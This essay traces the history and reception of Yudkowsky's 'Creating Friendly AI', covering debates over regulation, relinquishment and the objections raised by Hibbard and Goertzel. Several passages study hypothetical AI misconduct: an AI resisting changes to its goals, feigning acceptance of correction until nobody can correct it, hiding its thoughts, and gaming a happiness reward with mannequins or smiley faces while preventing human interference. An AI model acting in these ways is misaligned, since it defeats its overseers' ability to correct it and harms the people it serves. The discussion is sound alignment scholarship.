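Yudkowsky did not want Congress to pass *Creating Friendly AI* into law. He thought the main advantage Friendliness already had was that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem well. He expected a committee to override their judgement and choose badly. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like Asimov's Laws. He expected lawmakers to see an AI's ability to revise its own goals as a loophole, although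 in his design the AI needed that ability to correct its programmers' mistakes.

Inspectors would also have trouble checking an AI for Friendliness. Guidelines for nanotechnology could require a self-copying device to encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it, and an inspector can check this fairly easily. Yudkowsky compared a law on Friendliness to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into separate parts. Someone who doesn't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular. An inspector could confirm, with some difficulty, that an AI had certain features, but not that its programmers had been honest with themselves when they taught it.

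He also considered a review board of prominent scientists. Even a board that knew less than most researchers could help if at least one leading project knew less still, but it might do more harm than good by imposing its ideas on the better projects. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the subject. They could use lists of design features, test problems and measures of performance, along with their own judgement. As with nanotechnology, he expected a ban on AI research to hand the lead to a fringe group or a rogue state, which would care less about Friendliness.

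His objection to compulsory designs is persuasive, because in 2001 nobody had a tested theory of Friendliness to put into law. But a law could cover things that are easier to check. In his earlier plan, the Institute would quietly have rented the best supercomputer it could find for the AI's final run. A government could require the owners of such machines to report a customer like that, even if it knew nothing about the AI's goals. His trust in the best researchers is also least useful when many projects could win. Among a hundred leading projects, at least one will very probably know less than a review board, and with abundant computing power that project could decide the outcome. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in May 2003 that the Institute's analysis overlooked the importance of politics in creating safe AI.

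### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted to go much further than regulation. In April 2000 he published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, described the article as a challenge to technologists to consider the moral issues of their work.

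Joy drew his main lesson from the atomic bomb. In passages reproduced by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, he wrote that people should have learned from the making of the bomb and the arms race that followed, and that he felt responsible for work he might yet do. He thought the atomic scientists' experience showed that a project can continue beyond its makers' control, so people have to think before they build. The "only realistic alternative" he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous.

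One precedent is the United States' decision in 1969 to give up its biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to do the same. A treaty followed, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly continued its own programme, so the example can be used to support either side of the argument.

Yudkowsky mainly objected to Joy's use of the word "we". If "we" could agree to give up AI, he argued, "we" could more easily agree to end world hunger. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of small groups, and finally of a lone hacker in a basement. He would not believe that anyone could halt progress in computing until he saw the whole planet give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

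Others had already made similar objections. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on the Extropy Institute's website, dismisses Joy's ideas about relinquishment as unrealistic. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, also thought the technologies were inevitable, but he wanted ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. So one could reject relinquishment without sharing Yudkowsky's distrust of formal controls.

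Yudkowsky thought that relinquishment appealed to people mainly because they flinch from any risk of extinction and so prefer a plan that might eliminate it. He illustrated the mistake with two options. The first has a 95% chance of exposing humanity to a 90% risk of destruction and a 5% chance of avoiding the danger completely. The second is certain to expose humanity to a 20% risk. People may prefer the first because it offers a chance of complete escape, but its total risk is 0.95 × 90%, or about 86%.

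The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. With the same 90% and 20% figures, relinquishment is the better choice if its chance of success is above about 78%. If building a Friendly AI carries a 60% risk instead of 20%, relinquishment is better if its chance of success is above one in three. Joy could therefore accept Yudkowsky's way of reasoning and still reject his conclusion, if he thought Friendliness was much harder than Yudkowsky did.

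### Selective support

Yudkowsky's alternative was "selective support", which meant choosing the technology you prefer and trying to speed it up. A ban does nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass it, but a donor or programmer can help a good project immediately, and each additional supporter helps a little more. Yudkowsky described the Institute's strategy in these terms, saying that it had started a Friendly AI project, tried to persuade other projects to adopt Friendliness, and spread the theory as widely as it could.

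Yudkowsky thought that AI should come before other powerful technologies because it is the only one that people can give a conscience. A Friendly AI could help to make nanotechnology safe, whereas safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. Bostrom made much the same point about superintelligence. He proposed "differential technological development", speeding up technologies that reduce danger and slowing down those that create it. He also doubted that governments could completely prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but he was more willing than Yudkowsky to use state power. If self-copying machines became possible before a defence against them existed, he wanted an international system of monitoring and regulation, with force as a last resort against countries that refused to join. His 2003 paper also discussed the benefits and drawbacks of speeding up or slowing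 down superintelligence itself.

In the two-project race, money that saves the careful project a year cancels the whole burden and brings its chance of winning back to 50%. Persuasion would matter more if there were many projects and abundant computing power. If there were a hundred projects and advocates reduced each one's chance of being careless from 5% to 1%, the chance that all of them would be careful would rise from 0.6% to about 37%, though humanity would still probably lose.

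Advocacy could also backfire. To persuade people that Friendliness mattered, the Institute had to convince them that whoever built the first superintelligence might gain control of the world. Some might conclude that they should build it themselves. If ten projects became twenty, each with a 5% chance of being careless, the chance that all were careful would fall from 60% to 36%. Advocates would have to roughly halve each project's chance of being careless to get back to 60%.

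## How the Singularity Institute promoted the idea

Yudkowsky hoped that careless projects would become careful once their members understood Friendliness, so he needed something for them to read. In September 2000 he told the Extropians that he was taking a bit of time off from *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write a small paper on the subject. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that the paper had taken eight months. It was 740 kilobytes long, more than twice the length of the rest of *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

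This fits his warning that Friendliness might require great depth of understanding. It doesn't refute his estimate of a tenth, since an idea that takes many pages to explain can take few lines to code. But he had badly misjudged the size of his own paper, which is a reason to be careful with his forecast of the programming.

### From draft to launch

Yudkowsky circulated the version of 18 April 2001 among academics and futurists as a draft for "open commentary" before the official launch. The policy chapter took up 34 of the draft's 740 kilobytes. In the finished version, the estimate of effort appears in a single paragraph of that chapter, about three-quarters of the way through the text. Anyone who skimmed or read only about the design could easily have missed it.

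Yudkowsky also sent news of the draft to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit where he was a Senior Associate. In the announcement, he called the draft "the first specific proposal" for the design features and cognitive architecture of a benevolent AI. He hoped to discuss it at a Foresight gathering that weekend.

Yudkowsky kept revising until the launch. In May he split the work in two so that people could read *Creating Friendly AI* without first studying his theory of intelligence. He also made some headings more sober. "Anthropomorphic political rebellion is just plain silly" became "Anthropomorphic Political Rebellion is Absurdity", and "The secret actual definition of Friendliness" lost the word "secret". The copyright had passed from him to the Institute in April.

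On 15 June the Institute launched version 1.0, now 909 kilobytes long, along with separate recommendations, the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. (SIAI stood for the Institute's full name, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.) Version 1.0 opened with two endorsements. Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Eric Drexler, chairman of the Foresight Institute and author of the nanotechnology book *Engines of Creation*, credited the Institute with starting to fill one of the large gaps that remained in people's idea of the future. Both men praised the work in general terms, and neither mentioned how much programming Friendliness would take.

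### The press and the mailing lists

*Wired* covered the project the day after the draft came out. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, McCullagh (2001) introduced Yudkowsky as someone who had devoted his young life to "an undeniably unusual pursuit". Brian Atkins, the Institute's co-founder, took the article's photograph. The article was good publicity, but its headline referred to HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*, and so reminded readers of the film villains that Yudkowsky wanted them to forget. On 3 May the short article *What is Friendly AI?* appeared on KurzweilAI.net.

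Publicity mattered to the Institute partly because it affected funding. Yudkowsky argued that nonprofit projects depend more on public approval for funding than commercial ones do, so approval could help nonprofits catch up. He thought this would benefit humanity only to the extent that nonprofits paid more attention to Friendliness. He also expected public disapproval of AI to hurt careful projects along with careless ones, and thought misinformation had a good chance of peaking at the worst possible time.

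Some of the Extropians wanted to see software. Adrian Tymes had offered to help with part of Yudkowsky's earlier plan and been asked to wait for the notes. On 19 April Yudkowsky replied that work on Flare, the new programming language, couldn't start without at least one full-time person to run it, and that he had been too busy with "Friendly AI". Five days later Matthew Gingell compared a feature of Flare to a macro preprocessor, an ordinary tool that rewrites a program's text before it is compiled. He told Yudkowsky to leave the list, do some work and "accomplish something that can speak for itself". Yudkowsky answered that he was happy to take questions about Friendly AI because he had now written up that vision.

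Gingell had a point, because although a finished text can clarify a theory, only a working system could show how many hours each part of the AI took. The Institute published the estimate, which Yudkowsky described as a prediction of his theory, before it had begun to code its AI.

He had also collected questions people had been asking on mailing lists for years, and he asked readers of the draft to check his answers before sending comments. One question was how anyone could define Friendliness. He replied that if 95% of the Earth's population would consider it bad for an AI to wipe out humanity, programmers had at least one definite target, though hitting it was a separate problem. Another question was who he was to decide what Friendliness meant, and he answered, "Absolutely nobody!" He said a mature Friendly AI would give its programmers' morality no more weight than anyone else's. He wanted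 it to be at least as philosophically sophisticated as any human who had ever lived, and he gave Martin Luther King as his example.

### What the Institute asked of AI projects

The Guidelines contained the Institute's recommendations for developing Friendly AI, including features that AI projects might need in the near future. *Creating Friendly AI* supplied the theory. In it, Yudkowsky described three structural features and tied each one to a stage in the AI's development:

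| Feature | What the AI does | When the AI needs it |
|---|---|---|
| External reference semantics | Treats its highest goals as uncertain, and its programmers' statements as evidence about the right ones | When it could resist changes to its goals, or realise that such changes conflict with them |
| Shaper/anchor semantics | Learns what led its programmers to their moral judgements, so that it can detect their mistakes | When its decisions depend on why those statements count as evidence |
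| Causal validity semantics | Considers that the design of its goal system may be wrong, as well as the goals themselves | When it could have a harmful "philosophical crisis" about its own foundations |

The first feature addresses a problem with any planner that has fixed goals. If an AI's highest goal is to make paper, changing that goal will lead to less paper, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change. If it instead regards "make paper" as its best guess about what it should do, a correction from a programmer is useful information, provided the AI also believes that the programmer usually knows better. Yudkowsky thought programmers could add this feature to any existing AI that represented its goals explicitly.

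He illustrated the next step with a typing error. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", then corrects it to "Friendly". The AI can learn from this that the programmer had an intention, that something went wrong between the intention and the keyboard, and that the intention is what counts. Later the programmers correct a factual error in their own thinking, and the AI learns that intentions can also rest on mistakes. Eventually it learns that a programmer's moral ideas are valid because she reached them by valid rules, not merely because she thought them.

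Causal validity semantics extends this to the AI's own design. Hibbard (2003) quoted the fifth design recommendation, that an AI should model the causal process that led to its creation, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. An AI that knows why its programmers wrote a piece of code can notice that the code doesn't do what they wanted. Hibbard complained that the third recommendation, on changes to the AI's highest goals, and others relied on terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously.

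By the time an AI had any real general intelligence, Yudkowsky wanted it to have all three features in full, with a tested ability to question its own design.

### A lighter burden for companies

Yudkowsky expected less of companies than of the Institute. He advised any company that seriously believed its AI might surpass humans to add each structural feature one step before the AI needed it. For Friendship content, the knowledge of what is right, he recommended a "90/10" policy of supplying the 10% of the content that would do 90% of the job. The Institute would work two or more steps ahead and try to supply the rest, even if the last 10% of the job took 90% of the effort.

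He accepted that companies might not be able to spend much time on Friendliness, and might not want very scrupulous products. A chief executive, for example, would not want a data-mining program to argue against layoffs just in case they were unFriendly. He also thought that no commercial system of 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, and that companies should mainly make sure they could improve their systems later. If every goal in a program derives from one explicit set of goals, programmers can later turn some of the derived goals into independent drives, but turning independent drives into derived goals is much harder.

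The 90/10 policy could make the burden much lighter than a tenth. Suppose that an AI takes 100 programmer-years to build and that complete Friendliness takes another 10, with 2 for the structure and 8 for the content. (These numbers are invented.) If effort is proportional to the amount of content, the company's burden is

2 + (10% × 8) = 2.8 programmer-years

In the earlier race between two projects that each need about ten years, this would delay the careful project by 0.28 years instead of one and raise its chance of winning from about 36% to about 46%.

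A company's omissions could still matter a great deal. An AI that handles 90% of moral decisions correctly may do little harm at an advertising firm but a lot if it controls the world. Yudkowsky could reply that the policy saves effort only on the content, and the company still builds the structure that lets the AI correct that content later.

That defence depends on the company having the right structure in time. But Yudkowsky argued that when a hard takeoff becomes possible depends on computing power and on how well the AI can rewrite its own code, not on how much Friendship content it has. A company could therefore be one step ahead on its own schedule and still be too late. He conceded that external reference semantics alone would not be enough for a hard takeoff, except by accident.

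Yudkowsky took this danger seriously even for primitive programs. He thought the computer scientist Douglas Lenat had taken a real, though tiny, risk when he first switched on Eurisko, a program that learned its own rules of thumb. Nothing in its design would have made a superintelligent Eurisko friendly. Yudkowsky compared this with the Manhattan Project, where scientists considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and some of them later wrote a paper showing that it couldn't. As far as he knew, nobody else had ever regarded Eurisko as a risk.

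### The nanotechnology guidelines

The Institute probably took the idea of published guidelines from the Foresight Institute, whose *Foresight Guidelines* for molecular nanotechnology came out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Drexler was one of the twelve participants. Yudkowsky knew the organisation well and discussed its guidelines in *Creating Friendly AI*.

The workshop's participants wanted researchers and companies to regulate themselves before governments imposed badly informed controls. Their precedent was the US National Institutes of Health guidelines on recombinant DNA, from almost 25 years earlier. Privately funded researchers had voluntarily kept submitting their experiments for review under those guidelines. Bill Joy joined a later discussion in May 2000, a month after his article on relinquishment, and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.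 The next version included the idea of cheaper insurance for organisations that certified their compliance.

Many of Foresight's rules, including the one about encrypted blueprints, concern machines that can copy themselves. Encryption should make a faulty copy fail. Without it, a small error might produce a slightly different machine that still works, and a long series of errors might let the machines evolve. Other rules would make machines depend on a "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, or need a radio signal to copy themselves.

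An inspector could test these rules by changing one character of the blueprint, withholding the vitamin or switching off the transmitter. Friendliness has no equivalent test. Yudkowsky gave the example of "unity of will", in which an AI and its programmers can work together because they want similar enough things. To check this, an inspector would have to know what both the AI and the programmers want. An AI that accepts a correction during an inspection may regard its goals as uncertain, or it may be waiting until nobody can correct it. Yudkowsky's conservative assumptions included an AI that could hide its thoughts.

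He also thought that AI researchers often mistook a superficial resemblance for the real thing. Some had advertised their programs as having the same kind of neural architecture as the human brain, when an earthworm's brain would have been a fairer comparison. He thought a company might likewise install something called causal validity semantics that did very little.

The difference between the two sets of guidelines is partly a matter of degree. The Foresight Institute also asked developers to try to consider the environmental consequences of their work systematically, and an inspector would find it hard to tell whether they had really tried. But Foresight's participants wanted their rules to become specific enough for a law, possibly enforced through random inspections and penalties, while Yudkowsky preferred informal pressure. In version 4, the Foresight Institute turned its guidelines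 into scorecards that nanotechnology professionals, companies and regulators could use to assess themselves, though a company's rating of its own work is a weak check even on rules that an outsider could test.

### Builders, donors and a very small staff

Judging by how he used the arguments, the two parts of Yudkowsky's claim seem to have suited different audiences. When he discussed other AI projects, he argued that Friendliness would slow them only slightly, and he offered companies an even lighter version. In the preface, he asked readers for tax-deductible donations, and a page later he told them the future of humanity was at stake. He ended the policy chapter by recommending support for Friendly AI, through independent work or through the Institute, as the most effective way to influence the outcome. By 2005 the Institute's main donors were transhumanists and futurists who considered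 rogue AI a greater threat than nuclear or biological weapons.

The division was not strict. Builders also needed to hear about the stakes, or they would have had no reason to accept even a little extra work. A small task may also appeal to donors, because a small organisation has some chance of completing it.

The Institute needed much money, even though Friendliness was supposed to be little work, because it planned to build the whole AI. If the AI took 100 programmer-years and Friendliness another 10, about 91% of the programming that donors paid for would go into making the AI intelligent. This makes sense if the Institute gets the other 9% right, but otherwise the donors will have helped build the unfriendly AI they feared.

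In 2001 the Institute had one expert on Friendliness available, Yudkowsky, whom it also expected to lead its AI research once coding began. This limited the help it could offer companies, because a company might want an adviser to sign an agreement not to reveal or use its secrets, and Yudkowsky could not do so while he was preparing to build an AI. The Institute hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist", who would see all its research on Friendliness but take no part in building its AI, and could therefore sign such agreements. It did not yet have the money or the people for this.

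There was also little else for a company to read. Yudkowsky's list of web pages specifically about Friendly AI had two entries, an essay on machine ethics by J. Storrs Hall and a criticism of it by Peter Voss. In a later wiki entry, *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair summarised the book and repeated the claim about programmer effort without adding evidence. When Hibbard attacked the Institute's approach in May 2003, he was mainly worried about who would decide what the AI valued, and he did not dispute how many hours the programming would take.

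## Objections from Bill Hibbard and Ben Goertzel

Bill Hibbard and Ben Goertzel both wanted machines that would benefit people, and both doubted that Yudkowsky had shown how to build them. Neither offered his own estimate of how much programming the task would take. Hibbard thought the Institute had left out the most important work, which was political. Goertzel had endorsed *Creating Friendly AI*, but he doubted that anyone could settle the theory before there were intelligent machines to study.

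### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin, published his own proposal in the same year as Yudkowsky. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years. Like Yudkowsky, he rejected Asimov's Laws. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Instead of laws, he wanted to give machines emotions, by which he meant the values that guide their learning. In this kind of learning, called reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives rewards and penalties, and comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over time.

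His plan had three steps:

1. Build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire what they have learned into a more intelligent machine, so that human happiness rewards it and unhappiness penalises it.
3. Have that machine learn to predict people's future happiness, and use the predictions as rewards too.

Hibbard called the result unconditional love for all humans. The machine would have no values in its own interest. He also warned against simply maximising average happiness. If three people score 9, 8 and 4 for happiness, the average is 7, but it rises to 8.5 if the unhappiest one dies. He wanted the machine to be more like a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed.

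By 2004 Hibbard had changed the second step. In a conference paper that Yudkowsky later discussed with him, he proposed two sets of learning processes that run continuously. One set learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded by the agreement of the people it currently recognises. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded by human happiness as the first set currently defines it. Hibbard thought this was safer because intelligent machines would change the world, and a fixed idea of what a happy human looks like might go out of date.

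Hibbard gave no estimate of the work involved, but in 2003 he thought current or near-future technology could recognise emotions well enough. An emotion recogniser and its connection to the reward system might easily fit within a tenth of the programming for a whole AI, so he could have accepted Yudkowsky's figure for his own design. His criticisms mostly concern work that the figure leaves out.

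### The missing definitions

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard posted a critique of the Institute's theory to SL4 and another AI mailing list. He complained that the Institute ignored politics, that its Guidelines relied on undefined terms, that only a superintelligence could apply its definition of Friendliness, and that its model of intelligence was insufficient. Yudkowsky replied within a day.

Hibbard found no rigorous definitions of terms such as "mistaken" in *Creating Friendly AI*, so programmers or the AI would have to decide what the words meant. He feared that wealthy organisations would choose whatever meanings suited them.

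The estimate also omits the time programmers would need to decide what makes a moral judgement mistaken, which they must do before they can write code to detect such mistakes. Suppose the AI takes 100 programmer-years and the Friendliness described in the book takes 10. If working out the missing definitions takes another 30, the burden is 40%, not 10%.

Yudkowsky conceded the point about definitions with "Yes, I know", and called his book "confessedly incomplete". A working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He agreed it was alarming that he didn't yet have this. He could still have defended the estimate by treating the missing definitions as a matter of depth of understanding, which he had always kept separate from programmer effort. But the estimate would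 then cover only the work left after someone had done the hardest thinking.

The objection about superintelligence concerned a passage in which the AI divides human minds into three layers, "panhuman", "gaussian" and "personality". Roughly, these are what everyone shares, what varies along a bell curve, and what belongs to one individual. The AI then uses the first two layers to work out an unselfish morality. Hibbard pointed out that it would have to know most humans very well to do this, which would require a great deal of learning. The book gave no rigorous standard for the values that would guide the AI in the meantime.

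Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should not be acting in the real world. If it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said, perhaps with the power to veto instructions. Hibbard agreed about limiting young AIs, but replied that this AI would need access to large numbers of people in order to learn the layers. Yudkowsky accepted that the theory would be unfinished until someone had specified how to teach the AI. This admission is awkward for his prediction of how much programmer effort would be needed, because that effort includes teaching, which nobody had yet planned.

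### Where intelligence ends and Friendliness begins

The last complaint began as an argument about Bayesian reasoning, which means revising the probability of a belief as evidence comes in. Hibbard thought intelligence also needed sensory experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky thought both emerged from Bayesian reasoning, and compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine.

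Hibbard replied that he had never proposed non-Bayesian reasoning. He meant that the Institute had put parts of intelligence into its theory of Friendliness. For example, its Guidelines called for the AI to model the process that led to its creation, but he argued that any sufficiently intelligent machine would do that anyway as part of modelling the world.

If he was right, this supports Yudkowsky's claim that Friendliness is a small task. If 4 of the 10 programmer-years for Friendliness belong to intelligence, the AI takes 104 programmer-years and Friendliness takes 6, so the burden falls from 10% to about 6%. But the ratio then depends on where someone draws the line between intelligence and Friendliness, and nobody had built either. If the Institute's model of intelligence was also missing important parts, as Hibbard believed, then the estimate of 100 programmer-years for the AI was as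 uncertain as the 10 for Friendliness.

### Who chooses the values

Hibbard called the neglect of politics a "fundamental error". He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on the five-thousand-dollar ones on researchers' desks. He thought the corporations and governments that owned these computers would give the AIs values that served profit or political and military power. Researchers with better intentions would publish their ideas, sell them or work for hire, or the government might take over. Hibbard (2005), *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, gives the example of George Davida, a professor who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the United States government threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised the work.

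In that case the estimate could be exactly right and still leave out the main task. Ten programmer-years of work on Friendliness achieve nothing if the AI's owner replaces its goals. Building a public movement, passing laws and running an inspectorate would take a lot of effort, almost none of it programming.

Yudkowsky replied, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity. Without that knowledge, people would probably destroy the world by accident, whatever values they wanted it to have. He was much less worried about people with bad aims than about people whose AI would not do what they expected.

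This is a good reason to worry about accidents, but it doesn't answer Hibbard's objection, because someone could know how to represent humanity fairly and not want to. Yudkowsky found it "hard to believe" that anyone who truly understood the art would use it for something "so small and mean", but talented people often work for employers with narrow aims.

He also wrote in his reply that no guidelines he could produce would make a project safe unless its researcher understood enough to have written them from scratch. In 2001 he had hoped that a mediocre project might apply a theory published by someone else. Publishing the theory saves much less work if every project has to be able to rediscover it.

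### A draft regulation

Yudkowsky had opposed regulation in 2001, and on 26 May 2003 he challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard answered three days later, admitting that he had no practical experience of regulation. His draft regulation covered any machine that learns and can perform at least a set number of operations per second, perhaps 10^15. The machine's only initial reward would have to be human happiness, and experts in human behaviour would train the program that recognised happiness.

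He suggested two ways to enforce this. The strict one would allow only a government project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, to build such machines, with exemptions for harmless uses. The milder one would also license private projects, whose designers would have to convince inspectors on their teams that their work complied. Factories could build a device into powerful chips that would shut them down if someone connected too many without a certificate. Police could look for informers, and treaties could set up international inspections like those for nuclear energy.

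Hibbard argued that regulation would not necessarily let careless projects win, because having to hide their computers and staff would slow outlaws, while a government could give a safe project enormous resources. In the earlier race between two projects, Friendliness delays the careful project by one year and leaves it with a 36% chance of winning. If hiding delays the careless project by two years, the careful project's chance rises to 64%.

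The draft is more useful than a simple demand for Friendliness, because an inspector can measure a computer's speed without understanding the AI's goals. But the speed threshold was a guess, and Hibbard conceded that someone might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of his limit. The compulsory reward is a bigger problem, because if it is wrong, every project that obeys the law has to make the same mistake. Yudkowsky thought the reward was wrong. He replied that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would ban Hibbard's design, which he called "invariably fatal". Hibbard answered that a ban on reinforcement learning would ensure safety only by eliminating intelligence.

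Hibbard continued his campaign in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), which argued that machines threatened to end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence among people, and called for a broad political movement to regulate the machines' motives. In a message in May 2006, he complained that the Singularity Summit had no speaker in favour of regulating AI.

### Happiness or smiling faces

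Yudkowsky called the design fatal because of what a powerful machine might do to earn its reward. In a message of 29 May 2003, which Hibbard quoted, he argued that a drug could satisfy a reward for happy faces, voices and body language, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". If each happy face counts as one point, six billion happy people are worth 6 × 10^9 points, while a quintillion smiling mannequins are worth 10^18, more than a hundred million times as much. The design would seem to work until the AI was able to replace people with mannequins.

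Hibbard thought this described a crude machine that satisfies immediate urges. A baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, then learns about her as a person, and its values grow richer. He liked hearing happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. He expected an intelligent machine to learn, in the same way, that human happiness involves family, food, freedom and friends.

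The argument resumed in June 2006, after Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal in a draft paper and asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by a smiley face. He thought it made no sense to imagine a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a drawing from a person.

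Yudkowsky agreed that the AI could tell them apart. But noticing that two things differ is not the same as putting them in the categories the programmer wants. In his example, a learner sees three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats, marked "minus". Later, as a superintelligence, it meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. Two possible rules give these results:

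| Rule the AI might have learned | Correct on the 15 training examples | New things it marks "plus" |
|---|---|---|
| A smiling human | 15 | 2 human smiles |
| Anything shaped like a smile | 15 | 2 human smiles and 3 smiley faces |

The training examples cannot show which rule the AI has learned. There are 262,144 ways to sort eighteen new things into two groups, and without further assumptions the fifteen old examples rule out none of them. The AI's preference for one sorting has to come from its design. Yudkowsky's other illustration was an army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days. He argued that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if given the same pictures.

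So a better learner does not automatically correct the error. It will learn that its makers wanted happy people, but that knowledge changes what it does only if its reward depends on what they wanted. If the reward depends on smile-shaped things, the AI can use its knowledge of people to stop them interfering. As Yudkowsky put it, "The AI *is* the code," so there is no separate AI that reviews the code and checks whether it matches what its makers meant.

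Hibbard's best answer was his revised design, in which the AI's reward for recognising things depends on agreeing with people. By then he had repudiated the hard-wired values of 2001. He argued that people clearly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human, and that a better learner would be better at matching this consensus. Yudkowsky replied that the same problem would return one step later, with molecular speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" in place of people who agree.

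The revised design has a weakness of this kind. The process that decides who is human is rewarded when those it already counts as human agree with it. If it begins to count talking dolls as human, the dolls can approve that decision. Hibbard would reply that real people would object first, and they might, if they still had enough influence over the reward.

Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky had not proved that every reinforcement learner must fail. Yudkowsky had shown only that good results in training do not establish that the AI has the right goal. He also told Hibbard that "getting rid of the stupidness" was a huge challenge that intelligence alone could not solve, which makes Friendliness sound like much more than a routine tenth of the programming.

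Others later took Hibbard's side, including Loosemore, who argued in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that such disasters require a logically incoherent AI, which would probably notice the incoherence and make itself safer. But a machine can coherently pursue the goal of making smile-shaped objects, even if that goal conflicts with what its makers intended. Loosemore's argument works better for an AI that treats its makers' intentions as the standard for its goals, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2001 with his example of the typing error. Such an AI would have a reason to correct its mistakes, but someone would first have to work out how to build it.

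### Goertzel on goals that drift

Goertzel was building his own AI, Novamente, and at Yudkowsky's request he tried to explain how its goals would work. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) describes a goal called MaximizeFriendliness. Goertzel could approximate the hierarchy Yudkowsky wanted by keeping this goal constantly active and encouraging the system to treat other goals as means to it. In this design, putting Friendliness at the top mostly means adjusting settings and takes very little programming.

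He doubted that it would stay there. If the AI makes a small error while rewriting itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it will use this poorer judgement to plan and check its next change, so the errors may accumulate. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious and lasting damage, independently of the others, the AI has a 99.9% chance of getting through a thousand changes safely but only a 37% chance of getting through a million.

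The AI could have a second goal of never letting its idea of Friendliness change. Goertzel thought this would be very hard, because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from the others. The part labelled "Friendliness" might look the same while everything connected to it changed. He suggested that regular contact with friendly people might keep the AI's idea of Friendliness close to theirs, as contact does within a human culture, but he did not claim this would be enough.

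Two months later Goertzel (2002) added an objection to the hierarchy itself. He believed that complex minds naturally put abstract ideas above concrete ones, and he thought Friendliness to humans was too concrete for the top. An AI would probably reorganise such a hierarchy as it rewrote itself, he argued. A more general value, such as valuing life, might last longer but protect people less. Goertzel noted that for an AI with that value, valuing humans might be a minor rule, rather like the rules people have about cows.

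He described his model of the mind as only a hypothesis, and said no existing science could give the probability that an AI's goals would go wrong. Yudkowsky seemed to think this probability was fairly low, while he himself thought it was extremely high. In a message that Yudkowsky answered in May 2002, he compared their arguments to early theories of the weather, which looked convincing until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He expected people to understand AI morality much better after more progress with AI.

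Yudkowsky wanted stronger assurance. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he later described the ideal as an AI whose values come with a guarantee that would hold through a billion successive changes. Even a 50% chance of getting through that many would require the risk from each change to be below about one in 1.4 billion. Ordinary testing could not show that a risk was so small, so he needed something closer to a mathematical proof.

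### Improving the odds

Goertzel did not think a proof of Friendliness was achievable. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Joel Pitt argued that it would probably need big advances in mathematics, a formal definition of Friendliness, and perhaps a formal description of the physical world. They aimed instead for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that was "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly".

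Their nine suggestions covered much more than the design of a goal system. They proposed giving the AI the mental abilities people use in moral judgement, teaching it in stages, and organising its goals in a stable hierarchy. They would keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved, and connect the AI to the internet and its users. They also wanted to help people with opposing views find shared values, create a community of AIs that could correct one another, and let ethical theory develop alongside working systems. They wanted to develop advanced AI soon, before so much technology had accumulated that people with little interest in ethics could build one by brute force. In 2001, Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about computing power.

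This approach makes it difficult to separate Friendliness from the rest of the work. In their own system, OpenCog, a memory of past events would help the AI both to act intelligently and to judge a new situation by similar old ones. They also planned to leave much of the teaching to people playing a computer game, who would teach its characters right from wrong. If 1,000 players each spent 100 hours a year on this, they would contribute 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years, without adding to the programmers' hours.

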